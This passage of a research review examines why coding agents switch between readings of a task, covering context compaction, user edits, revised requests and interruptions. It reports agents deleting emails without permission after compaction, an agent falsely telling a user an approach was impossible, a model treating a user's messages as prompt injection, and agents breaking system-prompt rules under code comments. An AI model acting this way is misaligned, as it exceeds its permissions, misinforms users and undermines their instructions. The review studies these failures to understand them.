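Agents also repeated their mistakes. Claude used at most two different action sequences on 61% of the questions it got wrong in most runs, compared with 25% for Llama. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points. Mehta suggests that an early wrong action commits the agent to a wrong path. If so, randomness matters most at the start of a run, and the agent's earlier actions make a later change less likely.

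### A simple model of redrawing

To see how much this commitment matters, suppose there are two conflicting readings, A and B. At the first decision point, the agent chooses A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. At each later decision point, it keeps its current reading with probability s and otherwise chooses again with the same probabilities as at the first.

At every decision point, the probability of being on A is then p, because sp + (1 − s)p = p. To switch, the agent must redraw and get the other reading. The probability of going from A to B is p × (1 − s) × (1 − p), and the probability of going from B to A is the same. Over n decision points there are n − 1 opportunities, so:

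expected switches = 2p(1 − p)(1 − s)(n − 1)

With p = 0.8 and n = 10, an agent that redraws every time (s = 0) averages 2.88 switches. An agent with s = 0.95 averages 0.144, or about one switch every seven runs.

By the earlier formula for returns, the expected number is lower by the probability that the agent uses both readings:

expected returns = expected switches − (1 − P(all A) − P(all B))

Here P(all A) = p[s + (1 − s)p]ⁿ⁻¹, and P(all B) is the same expression with 1 − p in place of p.

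| Decision points (n) | Chance of keeping the reading (s) | Expected switches | Expected returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2.88 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.144 | 0.013 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 3.18 | 2.29 |
| 200 | 0.999 | 0.064 | 0.003 |

These figures all use p = 0.8. In a run with ten decision points, raising s from 0 to 0.95 cuts the number of switches by a factor of 20 and the number of returns by a factor of about 150, because a return requires at least two changes of reading. But with 200 decision points, the same 5% chance of redrawing at each point produces more than two returns per run. An agent that seems steady on short tasks could therefore switch back and forth on long ones, even if its chance of redrawing at each step is the same.

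The number of switches also depends on p. At s = 0 and n = 10, an agent that chooses each reading half the time makes 4.5 switches on average, while one that chooses A 99% of the time makes 0.18.

In this model, a run ends on A with probability p whatever the value of s, so we can estimate p by comparing the final programs from many runs, but we learn nothing about s.

The calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that p and s stay constant, that a redraw ignores everything the agent has done, and that no new information arrives. Real agents violate all of these assumptions. Code and tests for A should make A more likely in a redraw, a newly opened document can make B more likely, and losing the original plan could lower s abruptly. The value of 0.95 for s is arbitrary, because none of the repeated-run experiments above measured s. The evidence that early text locks in an outcome suggests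 that s is high while that text remains in the context window.

### Switching inside one stretch of reasoning

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) looked more directly at changes of approach within a model's reasoning. It studied the first open models that produced long reasoning before answering, mainly QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. The models often marked a new approach with words such as "alternatively". On difficult problems, wrong answers contained about five times as many changes of approach as right ones, perhaps partly because harder problems lead to both more attempts and more errors.

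Wang and colleagues argue that the models often dropped good ideas too early, which they call underthinking. Their score for a wrong answer is the share of its tokens that come after the first promising approach:

underthinking = 1 − (tokens up to the end of the first promising approach) / (all tokens)

In one example, the first of 25 approaches could have led to the solution. That approach ended at token 411 of 7,681, which gave the answer a score of 0.946. An answer with no promising approach scores 0.

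"Thoughts Are All Over the Place" reports that more than 70% of wrong answers contained at least one promising approach, but the evidence for this is weak. The language models that judged the approaches were given the correct answer, and when tested on known cases, they approved 10 of 55 bad approaches. If such errors are independent, an answer with ten bad approaches has an 87% chance of at least one false approval.

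Discouraging the changes is a better test. The researchers lowered the scores of words such as "alternatively" by 3 during the first 600 tokens of each approach. Because the scores are logarithmic, this multiplies the odds of such a word by e⁻³, or about 0.05. A word with a 20% chance of coming next would drop to about 1.2%.

| Model and test | Switching words, without → with penalty | Accuracy, without → with penalty |
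|---|---|---|
| QwQ, hard MATH500 problems | 12.6 → 5.7 | 83.1% → 83.7% |
| QwQ, GPQA science questions | 21.1 → 7.3 | 57.6% → 59.1% |
| QwQ, AIME 2024 mathematics | 16.1 → 13.9 | 38.3% → 44.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 8.2 → 4.5 | 61.4% → 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 13.8 → 5.7 | 73.8% → 74.8% |

Accuracy rose every time, so at least some of the changes were probably harmful. But the biggest gain came with the smallest drop in switching words, and DeepSeek-R1 gained only one point even though its switching words fell by more than half. The number of changes therefore seems to explain little of the benefit.

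More recently, *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found instability in answers as well as approaches. Models often reached a correct answer and then moved away from it, and the probability of staying correct fell sharply as they kept reasoning. These experiments all concern approaches to a problem or answers to it. A model that switches from algebra to geometry and back still has the same reading of the problem.

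Bjarnason and colleagues expect variation between runs to grow as tasks get longer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a version of this idea. They divided a model's average error into bias, which is the part that repeats from run to run, and variance, which is the part that changes:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

For a single software test that an agent passes with probability p, the average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals p. It is 0 for a test the agent always fails and 0.8 for a test it passes four times out of five. "Incoherent" here means that the agent fails inconsistently, so its error-incoherence can rise because it passes more often.

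Across science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, models' errors were more incoherent when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain some of that, since harder tasks take longer. So Hägele and colleagues split the runs of each coding task at the median number of actions. The longer runs were more incoherent, although they scored about the same as the shorter ones. This doesn't show that length caused the incoherence, because an agent that has made a mistake may need more steps.

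Like other comparisons between runs, this measure can't detect switching within a single run. Averaging several answers reduced the variance roughly in proportion to their number, but the researchers point out that this is impractical for agents whose actions can't be undone.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the most literal example of going back and forth, a behaviour called "answer thrashing". In one training transcript, the model repeatedly calculated the area of a triangle as 24, wrote 48, noticed the mistake and wrote 48 again, commenting at one point, "I keep writing 48 by accident." Its final response derived 24 but gave the area as 48.

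The main cause seems to have been a wrong answer key in training rather than random sampling. Because of the error, the model had received a higher reward for 48 than for the correct 24. Anthropic traced the output to an internal feature associated with saying "48", which was already active while the model processed the problem statement. The model had apparently memorised 48, while its reasoning kept producing 24. In terms of the redrawing model, the draws were biased towards 48, so the model returned to it however often it reached 24.

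Anthropic often found this behaviour on problems with incorrect answer keys, but didn't see such distressed reasoning in ordinary pilot use and doesn't expect it to be common outside training. The two numbers were also competing answers to one clear question, and the model wrote no code for either. A coding agent could conceivably face a similar conflict over how to read a task, for example if its training favoured absolute timeouts while the project's documents called for idle ones, but the transcript is not evidence that this happens.

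## How truncation and summaries can change the reading

The code, tests and messages an agent has produced help it stick to its reading of the task, but in a long run the harness eventually removes most of that text from the context window. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compacted histories of about 100,000 tokens into summaries that were on average 182 times shorter. Anything that kept the agent on reading A has to fit into those few hundred tokens or be preserved somewhere else.

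### One compaction, step by step

The threshold that triggers compaction is usually 90–95% of the context window, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.

Most coding sessions are never compacted. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) logged how 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. They inferred a compaction when the model's input shrank by at least 64,000 tokens, starting from at least 75% of the session's peak, and then stayed below 75% of its size before the drop for three more steps. By this rule, 9.7% of 4,265 sessions compacted at least once. TraceLab's *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?* extends the count to 8,058 sessions and reports compaction in 8.8% of them, including 17.4% of Codex sessions and 4.4% of Claude Code sessions.

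These shares are low partly because most sessions are short. The median session in the first count had one user request and 25 tool calls, so the share is presumably much higher among runs that last for hours. Sessions that were compacted at least once were compacted 3.5 times on average, and 79.2% of compactions came after a tool result, in the middle of a task, when the user may not have been watching.

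The harness then shortens the history, using one or more of these methods:

| Method | What it removes | What the agent still sees |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Old messages, whatever they say | The latest messages, sometimes also the first |
| Clearing tool output | Old file contents, search results and test results | Messages, and the name and arguments of each tool call |
| Removing reasoning | The agent's earlier thinking | Messages, tool calls and results |
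| Self-summary | The history as a whole | The model's own account of it |

Truncation can delete the request itself. Clearing tool output can delete a document that settled which reading was right, although the agent can still see that it opened the file. Removing reasoning deletes any alternative readings the agent considered but didn't mention elsewhere. A summary can keep any of this information, but in different words, and a tentative choice between readings may appear as a fact or be left out.

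Many harnesses combine methods. Rombaut found that OpenCode, an open-source harness, first clears tool outputs older than the most recent 40,000 tokens, then asks a model for a summary. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, was the only one of the 13 agents to add a turn in which the model checks whether its summary has lost anything important.

Compaction doesn't touch the project's files, and many harnesses keep a full log of the session, but the agent sees that log only if it opens it. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) explains why harnesses don't write a fresh summary from the full log at every query. With Claude Fable 5, turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Harnesses therefore carry the shortened history forward, and the next compaction summarises the previous summary. Codex warns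 users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

Finally, the harness opens a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Claude Code also warns the model that the summary may be out of date and tells it where to find the full transcript. According to *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026), Claude Code then asks the model to carry on "as if the break never happened".

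### A summary that loses the choice

Suppose the agent in the Django project chooses reading A, in which the clock starts at login, because of the compliance document, and writes the same settings and test for it as before. The context window then fills up, and the model writes this summary:

*Goal: sessions expire after 30 minutes. Done: cookie age set to 1,800 seconds, session tests pass. Next: build the long application form.*

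Every statement in it is true, and an agent could continue the work from it. But it fits reading B just as well.

| What the agent knew | In the summary? | On disk? |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions last 30 minutes | Yes | Yes, in the settings file |
| The clock starts at login | No | Only in the test |
| The clock could have started at the last click | No | No |
| Why the agent chose login | No | Only in the compliance document |

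The settings file doesn't help much, because reading A only requires saving on every request to stay off, which adds no line to the file. While building the form, the agent notices that slow users will lose their work, so it turns that setting on, and the test fails. The agent can infer from the failure that the earlier code was written for A, but not why, and the goal in the summary fits either reading. The agent may search for the reason and find the compliance document, or it may decide that the test is out of date and rewrite it for B.

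One more sentence in the summary would probably have prevented this: "The clock starts at login, not at the last click, because compliance requires a new password every half hour."

### Why every summary loses something

A summary has to be written before anyone knows what the agent will need from it. Tirmazi and colleagues treat this as a communication problem. Alice sees the whole history and sends Bob one message of limited length. Bob then receives a question and must answer it from that message alone. The researchers prove that the smallest summary that can answer a given set of questions within a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that lets Bob do the same. Known results about such messages therefore also apply to summaries.

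A summary that is too short cannot always preserve every choice in a history. Suppose a history contains k independent choices with two options each, so there are 2ᵏ possible histories. A summary of exactly B bits can take only 2ᴮ forms, so if B is smaller than k, at least two histories have the same summary. They differ in at least one choice, and an agent that works from the summary alone will get that choice wrong for one of them.

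Recording that the agent chose reading A over reading B takes one bit of information, and even a summary of a few hundred tokens has room for that. The length limit therefore doesn't explain why a summary would lose this choice. The harder problem is that the model must guess which of perhaps thousands of details will matter later. Once the code works, when a timer starts may not seem important enough to include.

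The researchers also tested a deployed system, Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8. They gave it 15,000 web addresses and told it that the summary would be used only to check whether a given address had been on the list. The summaries, about 14,000 bits each, described the kinds of addresses on the list but didn't identify the individual addresses. When the model answered from these summaries, it was wrong 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the time in three runs, no better than guessing. With the full list in its context, it was wrong only 2% of the time. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item is in a set, would be wrong about a third of the time at the same size as the summaries.

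A list of arbitrary addresses is much harder to summarise than a design decision. The theory also assumes that the agent can't look anything up, but a coding agent can reopen its files, so the theory applies most directly to information that exists only in the conversation, such as the user's remarks and the agent's reasons. Tirmazi and colleagues analyse one compaction and leave repeated compaction as an open problem, but note that each further round can only discard more information.

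### What summaries drop in practice

Salle and colleagues examined which instructions real summaries lose. Part of their study used ProgramBench, in which an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The first message contains three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. After a compaction, the agent sees these rules only if the summary repeats them. The instructions for writing the summary explicitly called for constraints that should persist.

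| Model | Average rules missing (of 3) | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

A language model judged the summaries, and a person who labelled 110 of them without seeing its verdicts mostly agreed with it.

The average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 at the first compaction to 1.93 at the tenth and 2.65 at the thirtieth. Salle and colleagues attribute this to the chain of summaries, since nothing brings back a rule once a summary has dropped it. But part of the rise may come from a changing mix of models, which could raise the average even if no model got worse. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Claude about five times, so the late summaries probably come mostly from GPT-5.3-Codex, which drops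 the most rules.

Losses were smaller in real work. The same researchers took 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, and extracted 269 constraints users had stated before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, which say what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of limits on what the agent may change. A second judge model, from another developer, put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19% but found a similar pattern.

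In the session example, the agent itself decided that the clock starts at login. If the user had said so, the summary would probably have kept it, because it would have been a feature requirement. The SWE-chat analysis excluded constraints that only the agent had stated, so the 81% figure doesn't measure how often summaries preserve an agent's own reading of a request.

Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses for side constraints, which are user instructions about how to do the work that stay in force across later steps, such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm". In their test suite, CONPACT, they inserted 15 constraints, one at a time, into 50 long histories each from ordinary chats, tool-using agents and research agents. After they compacted the histories, the constraint was still there 17% of the time on average.

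Retention varied widely around that average, which seems to be the plain mean over eight compaction methods and three kinds of history. Two of the methods don't write summaries. One keeps only the last five turns, the other deletes individual tokens with a small model, and both preserved almost nothing. On the same scores, summaries by the open-weight models kept about 9%, and those by GPT-5.4-mini about 50%, although GPT-5.4-mini was tested on longer histories and in fewer trials. Its retention ranged from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the history and the summary prompt.

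The researchers made each chat history by joining separate conversations on related topics, 128 on average, so a summariser could reasonably assume that an instruction from the first conversation no longer applied in the last. But each research history was a single run, and the open-weight models did little better on those.

The test more relevant to coding used 126 constraints that already appeared in GitHub issues, along with the trajectories of agents that had worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Keeping the last five turns preserved 17.5% in this test, because agents sometimes repeated a constraint while they worked. This suggests that an agent's reading is more likely to be kept if the agent mentions it now and then.

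A constraint's position in the history also affects whether it survives summarisation. With one summariser, instructions in a tool-using agent's history survived 36% of the time when they came in the first user message, 57% in the middle and 80% in the last message. The original request is usually in the first message, where instructions were least likely to survive. Repeating an instruction or marking it as important also helped, but neither made retention reliable. A separate program that collects constraints and attaches them to the summary preserved over 90% of them.

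The gap between 81% in SWE-chat and 28.6% at best in the GitHub tests probably reflects different models, prompts and kinds of constraint. (Salle and colleagues also mention the 17% figure, citing an earlier version of the CONPACT study, so it isn't a second measurement.)

### Stable scores despite the losses

If compaction often made agents change course for the worse, their scores should fall as they compact more. Salle and colleagues tested this on a few tasks from each of three benchmarks: PaperBench, where agents write code to reproduce machine-learning papers; ProgramBench; and PostTrainBench, where agents improve a small language model within ten hours. They ran each task twice in each setting and forced compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

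With a compaction threshold of 160,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run, compared with twice at 380,000. Scores barely changed for either GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. Both models have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored about 0.60 on PaperBench with thresholds of 260,000 or more, but 0.38 at 160,000. Its ProgramBench scores stayed roughly flat. Results on PostTrainBench varied too much to interpret, and Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom compacted at any threshold. All these scores exclude runs that failed to produce a valid submission.

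The researchers also compared five strategies at the 160,000-token threshold. None reliably beat an ordinary self-summary, and some were worse for particular models:

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 on PaperBench | GPT-5.3-Codex on PaperBench |
|---|---|---|
| Self-summary | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Self-summary after clearing old tool output | Similar | Similar |
| Self-summary, with the full history saved to a file | Similar | About 0.24 |
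| Self-summary after removing old reasoning | 0.43 | No loss |
| Summary by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well with every strategy. Removing reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score by 0.16, which fits the idea that the reasons for earlier choices matter, but it didn't hurt the other two models. Saving the full history to a file meant that the lost content could in principle be recovered, but this didn't improve any model's results.

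Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the goal is fixed, no user adds instructions along the way, and the agent's progress is in its files, so it can recover most of what it needs by reading them. These conditions also give the agent few chances to switch readings. When a request is unclear, the agent can lose more in compaction, because its files may not show which reading it chose.

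A stable score doesn't rule out switching either, since a return can leave no trace in the final program.

### From a lost instruction to a changed course

The studies so far show that summaries lose instructions. The evidence is mixed on whether agents then act differently.

Salle and colleagues checked whether agents broke rules more often after a summary dropped those rules. In ProgramBench runs with no violations before the first compaction, agents broke a dropped rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a kept rule in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). In SWE-chat, among constraints that came up again, agents violated 7 of 24 dropped ones (29%) and 26 of 137 kept ones (19%). Agents broke dropped rules more often in both datasets, but either difference could easily be chance (p = 0.33 and p = 0.28). Claude broke a rule before the first compaction in 10 of the 12 runs where it broke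 any, so compaction can't explain most of its violations.

Wang and colleagues observed a much larger effect in an email experiment. They asked an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, and told it not to act until they said so. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but after compaction and a neutral message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them.

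The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). Restating the instruction after compaction, with the same summary and mailbox, reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. These comparisons are better evidence than the jump from 0 to 30, because later parts of a session may be riskier anyway.

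The 13 remaining sessions suggest that the missing instruction wasn't the only problem. In one published session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. The summary seems to have introduced this conflicting reading, and the agent followed it.

By contrast, losing an instruction often made little difference in the GitHub tests. After each compaction, the researchers gave a model two next steps and asked which was right. It chose the one that respected the constraint 80–86% of the time, although the summaries had kept at most 28.6% of the constraints. Even with the method that kept only 0.8% of them, the model complied 80.2% of the time. It could usually infer the right behaviour from the remaining context or from its own defaults. A strong default reading of a task can survive compaction in the same way.

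Instructions can also become less effective without any compaction. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes the deletion of instructions by a summary from their gradual weakening in a long conversation. CONPACT shows both. When the model saw a tool-using agent's full history, including the constraint, it chose the compliant answer 65.1% of the time, compared with 46.1% when the constraint had never been there. When the researchers placed the constraint directly after a summary, compliance was at least 95.7% with every method. So keeping the full history doesn't fully solve the problem, and a summary followed by the constraint can work better.

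Woolford and Suzuki come closest to showing that compaction changes a coding agent's course of action. In one session they found, the user complained that text copied from the agent's terminal contained stray spaces and line breaks. The agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B in a harness called Pi, decided in its reasoning to modify Pi's copy function. Compaction happened before it wrote any of the code. Afterwards it built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. When the user objected, it found that approach again.

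The researchers restarted the session many times from just before the compaction:

| History after the restart | Runs that kept the original plan |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| Pi's default summary | 13 of 35 |
| pi-vcc, an automatic digest of the session | 12 of 35 |
| Word-for-word record of all messages, with a tool for searching the full log | 24 of 35 |

Another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, kept the plan in none of 20 runs after the default summary. It kept the plan in 14 of 20 runs with a version of the word-for-word record whose search tool couldn't return old reasoning.

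None of the compaction methods kept the sentence where the agent made its decision. The word-for-word record probably worked better because it kept what the agent had said while acting on that decision, and in many runs the agent could work out the plan from this. In the uncompacted runs, the agent sometimes raised the same doubts about its plan but always decided to keep it. After compaction, it often raised those doubts again and decided against the plan.

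This was more a change of plan than of reading. The agent abandoned the plan in 101 of 210 compacted Qwen runs, which included tests of modified versions of the word-for-word record. In 65 of those 101, it had come to believe that the plan was technically impossible. It gave up the plan for a narrower scope in only 7, for instance because the user had asked for a "normal" extension. In one of these 7, the agent rediscovered the original method and then rejected it as not normal. Woolford and Suzuki describe this as a new reading of the request, on a point the agent had settled before compaction. It isn't strictly a switch, though, because the agent hadn't yet built anything for the earlier reading.

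The experiment also covers only one case, which the researchers selected because compaction had visibly gone wrong in it, and the method that did best was their own. But it shows that a choice that is stable under the full history can become fragile once a summary replaces that history. In the redrawing model, an agent still has its earlier choice at the next decision point with probability s + (1 − s)p, which is never less than s. Since only 37% of runs kept the plan after the default summary, s for that plan was at most about 0.37 at that point, within sampling error.

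No experiment has measured s for a reading of an unclear request. Suppose an agent redraws its reading at every compaction and at no other time, with p = 0.8 and nothing carried over (s = 0). In a session with four compactions, close to the average for Codex sessions with at least one compaction, it would average 1.28 switches and 0.61 returns. Code and tests on disk should lower both numbers, unless the agent rewrites them to fit its new reading.

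## How user changes, interruptions and inherited work can change the reading

An agent can return to a rejected reading even when its whole history is still in the context window, because every new message, edit or file adds to the history that P(B | request, history) depends on. Suppose the agent in the Django project starts with reading A, then switches to B after the user explains that the 30 minutes should run from the last click. The first plan and the old test are still in its context, and new text that fits them can make A more probable again.

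### When the user edits the code

Users often change code while an agent is working on it. *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of SWE-chat sessions.

They then tested what happens when such a change is wrong. Their benchmark, SWE-Touch, uses 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified. For nearly all of them, a separate agent wrote a plausible-looking edit, seven lines long on average, that conflicts with the correct fix. When the agent under test reached the relevant code, the software inserted this edit, along with a message in which a simulated user vouched for it. The software made up to three attempts per run, with increasingly insistent messages.

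The wrong edits lowered the share of bugs fixed by 7.7 percentage points on average across nine models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 lost less than 2 points each, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. Seven of the models also received helpful edits. Their average changed by 0.1 points with the helpful edits and fell by 7.2 with the wrong ones. The helpful edits came only once per task, so the comparison isn't exact, but interruption alone doesn't seem to explain the drop.

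For four models, the researchers tested the message and the edit separately. The table shows the change in percentage points:

| What the agent received | GPT 5.5 | GLM 5.1 | MiniMax M2.7 | Qwen 3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message only | −2.0 | +2.5 | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| Edit only | −1.0 | −4.0 | −9.5 | −2.5 |
| Both | −2.0 | −1.5 | −12.0 | −3.0 |

These figures come from one run per setting, so the smaller differences could be chance. But MiniMax M2.7 did much worse when the code changed and no worse when it only received a message. For some models, changing the code can affect performance more than what the user says about it.

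Tan and colleagues also examined what agents did after the last edit in 90 runs. Agents removed the edit or worked against it in 64 runs, followed it in 25 and did neither in one. The sample was roughly balanced between successes and failures, so these shares don't show how often agents follow edits in general. Eighteen of the 64 runs failed even though the agent had removed the edit or worked against it.

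A larger audit covered 526 failed runs on tasks that the same model had solved without the user's edit. In 63.3% of those runs, the conflicting behaviour introduced by the edit was still active in the final program. In one Django task, the reported bug was that a rename was being saved to the wrong database. GLM 5.1 corrected the line that saves the rename but kept the user's edit above it. That edit skipped every database except the default one, so the corrected line never ran for the databases that needed it.

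Claude Opus 4.8 made a different mistake on another Django bug. It dismissed the user's messages as a prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack an agent, and wrote the correct fix itself. But it never removed the user's edit, so the final file contained the fix followed by three copies of that edit.

Following the edit wasn't justified by the benchmark's tests, but in ordinary work a user can overrule the original bug report, and this user kept insisting. An agent that returned to an earlier reading because of the user's edit would not be oscillating, since the edit is new information. Pointing out the conflict would probably be the best response, although it wouldn't have helped much here, because the simulated user had been instructed never to express uncertainty.

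*SWE-Shift* (2026) sets out what agents should do after 12 kinds of change to a project. If a user adds valid code where the agent is working, the agent should preserve that code's behaviour and finish the original task. If the user changes the contract of a public interface, the agent should meet the new contract.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that comments in the code could lead coding agents to violate system prompt instructions, especially when those instructions conflicted with security or privacy. Violations tended to become more frequent over time. A comment about security might therefore lead an agent to favour reading A in the session project, because A logs users out sooner, but the experiments didn't test ambiguous requests.

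### When the user changes their mind

In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied users who legitimately revise a request, unlike the users in SWE-Touch, who are wrong. They turned tasks with known answers into conversations in which a simulated user adds, withdraws and replaces requirements. They included a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade. After the last revision, the user asks for the final answer without repeating the requirements that still apply.

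Eight models attempted 125 of these tasks. They fully solved 57.6–64.0% when they received the final request all at once, but 18.4–26.4% in the conversations with the most revisions. In these tasks, a model was always justified in switching to the latest version of the request and never in returning to an earlier one.

Conversation length doesn't explain most of this loss. In a control, the user gave the whole request in the first message and then only confirmed it, for as many turns as the conversations with revisions had. The control's average score was 0.734 out of 1, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 with revisions. But the conversations with revisions could also reveal the task bit by bit, unlike the control, so some of the loss may come from the gradual disclosure.

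The scores also don't show how often agents acted on an old goal. In failed runs where the user had withdrawn a requirement, agents often correctly left it out but failed for another reason. In tasks that required function calls, a common mistake was putting a replacement value in the wrong field.

A further test shows more directly what an old conversation can do when the current request is also in the context. Zhang and colleagues kept the conversation and inserted the exact final requirements before the last answer:

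| What Qwen3.5-122B received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Final request in one message | 0.778 |
| Conversation with revisions | 0.367 |
| Same conversation, plus another model's list of current requirements | 0.467 |
| Same conversation, plus the exact final requirements | 0.549 |

Supplying the exact requirements closed only 44% of the gap. Something in the earlier conversation still lowered the score, but the experiment doesn't show whether it was the old requirements, the model's own replies or something else.

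The list in the third row comes from StateForge, a system the researchers built. After every user message, a model updates the list and removes withdrawn requirements and any conclusions based on them. StateForge outperformed two harnesses that compress the conversation, which scored 0.354 and 0.392. But it wasn't reliably better than an ordinary recap with a similar budget, so the benefit may come from restating the request in any form.

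In a separate test, the agent attempted 100 tasks in simulated services such as food delivery. Revisions to the request lowered its partial-credit score by 0.103, but the drop disappeared when the user restated the final request at the end.

Only 20 of the 125 main tasks were programming exercises, and none involved a long coding run. In an earlier calibration of the benchmark, scores for programming and mathematics fell most as revisions increased, while scores for function calls rose.

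### When the agent has the current fact but uses an old one

In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a related failure they call "state drift", in which the relevant fact is in the context but the agent acts on an outdated or incomplete version of it. A better search tool wouldn't help, because the agent already has the fact.

The first search for state drift used a version of LongMemEval, an existing memory test, in which the prompt always contains the necessary evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong, and judges from two model families both labelled 16 of those errors as state drift. That is 44% of the errors but only 5% of the questions. Human annotators tended to find less drift than the judges did, so these shares are probably too high.

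Fan and colleagues built StateMemBench, a set of 234 conversations about research projects, shopping and personal finance. For each question, a program calculates the correct answer and the wrong answer that a particular careless reading would produce. With the whole conversation in its context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 14.9% of 322 questions correctly and gave the predicted wrong answer to 64.0%.

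Most of these conversations contained only about 3,000 tokens, so their length can't explain such low scores. But the researchers designed them to induce these mistakes, which agents probably make much less often in ordinary work.

Two of the traps have close parallels in code. In one, a competing value appears in the conversation more often than the correct one. The session project could have the same problem if login comes up in ten comments but the rule that the clock starts at the last click appears in only one message. In the other, someone changes a value but not the figures calculated from it. Similarly, an agent might restart the logout timer with every click but still show a warning 25 minutes after login.

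An agent can't avoid all of these traps by trusting whatever it read last, because some conversations test whether it will give up an older decision that is still correct.

Having the model write out how each relevant value had changed before it answered raised accuracy by 32 to 67 points across six memory and search systems, on samples of 60 questions. In a control, equally long but less structured notes produced some of the gain, leaving 15 to 32 points attributable to the structure. The instructions targeted the benchmark's own traps, so I expect smaller gains elsewhere.

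### Interruptions by other tasks

Work on other tasks can also make an agent lose track of what it was building. In *Switch-SWE*, Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026) split each of 200 coding tasks from 19 Python projects into a series of requests. In one session, the agent received the requests in a row. In another, it worked on four other unfinished tasks from the same project between requests. Each task had its own copy of the project, so the other work couldn't overwrite its files, and every request named the copy to use.

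Interruptions lowered the task completion rates of seven agents by an average of 11.5 points, with losses ranging from 6.0 to 15.0 points. The interruptions contained no new information about the main task, so the agents had no reason to read it differently. The average loss was 8.1 points when the interrupting tasks involved the same folders as the main task and 14.9 points when they involved different folders, but the main tasks also differed between these two groups.

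One task concerned Click, a library for building command-line programs. Under the first request, a default value of True should stay True for an ordinary on/off flag, but for a flag that stands for some other value, it should select that value. A later request extended this rule to defaults calculated by a function.

Without interruptions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash applied one rule to both kinds of default and passed every test. In the interrupted session, it protected on/off flags only when a function calculated the default, so the final code treated the same value in two incompatible ways. It passed three of the seven tests for the new behaviour. This wasn't a switch between readings, because the agent had never built the first rule correctly. Before the interruption, it had assumed that the rule was already in place.

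Other failures had nothing to do with how the agent read the task. In a task from Moto, a library that simulates Amazon's cloud services, GPT-5.6 Sol made the intended repair in the right copy of the project. At the end, it inspected the changes in all five copies and failed to submit a usable patch. The 11.5-point loss therefore does not measure how often agents changed their reading.

Context dropped during compaction could also explain some of the loss. Each harness's normal compaction stayed on, and interrupted sessions processed 4.5 to 11.1 times as many tokens as uninterrupted ones.

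Chang and colleagues also built a module that helps an agent resume a task. One part selects the messages and tool results that belong to the current task, and keeps the full available history when it is unsure. The other maintains notes on each task's goal, constraints, progress and remaining work. They tested the module with two models in OpenCode:

| Session | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
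| Uninterrupted, no module | 46.5% | 49.0% |
| Interrupted, no module | 31.5% | 43.0% |
| Interrupted, selected history | 42.5% | 46.5% |
| Interrupted, selected history and notes | 47.0% | 48.5% |

The full module nearly eliminated the loss for both models. Selecting the history produced most of the gain for DeepSeek, while the notes added 2 points for GLM-5.3, or four tasks out of 200. The module also included an instruction for the harness to preserve every task's requirements during compaction, so better summaries may account for part of the improvement.

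### Taking over another agent's history

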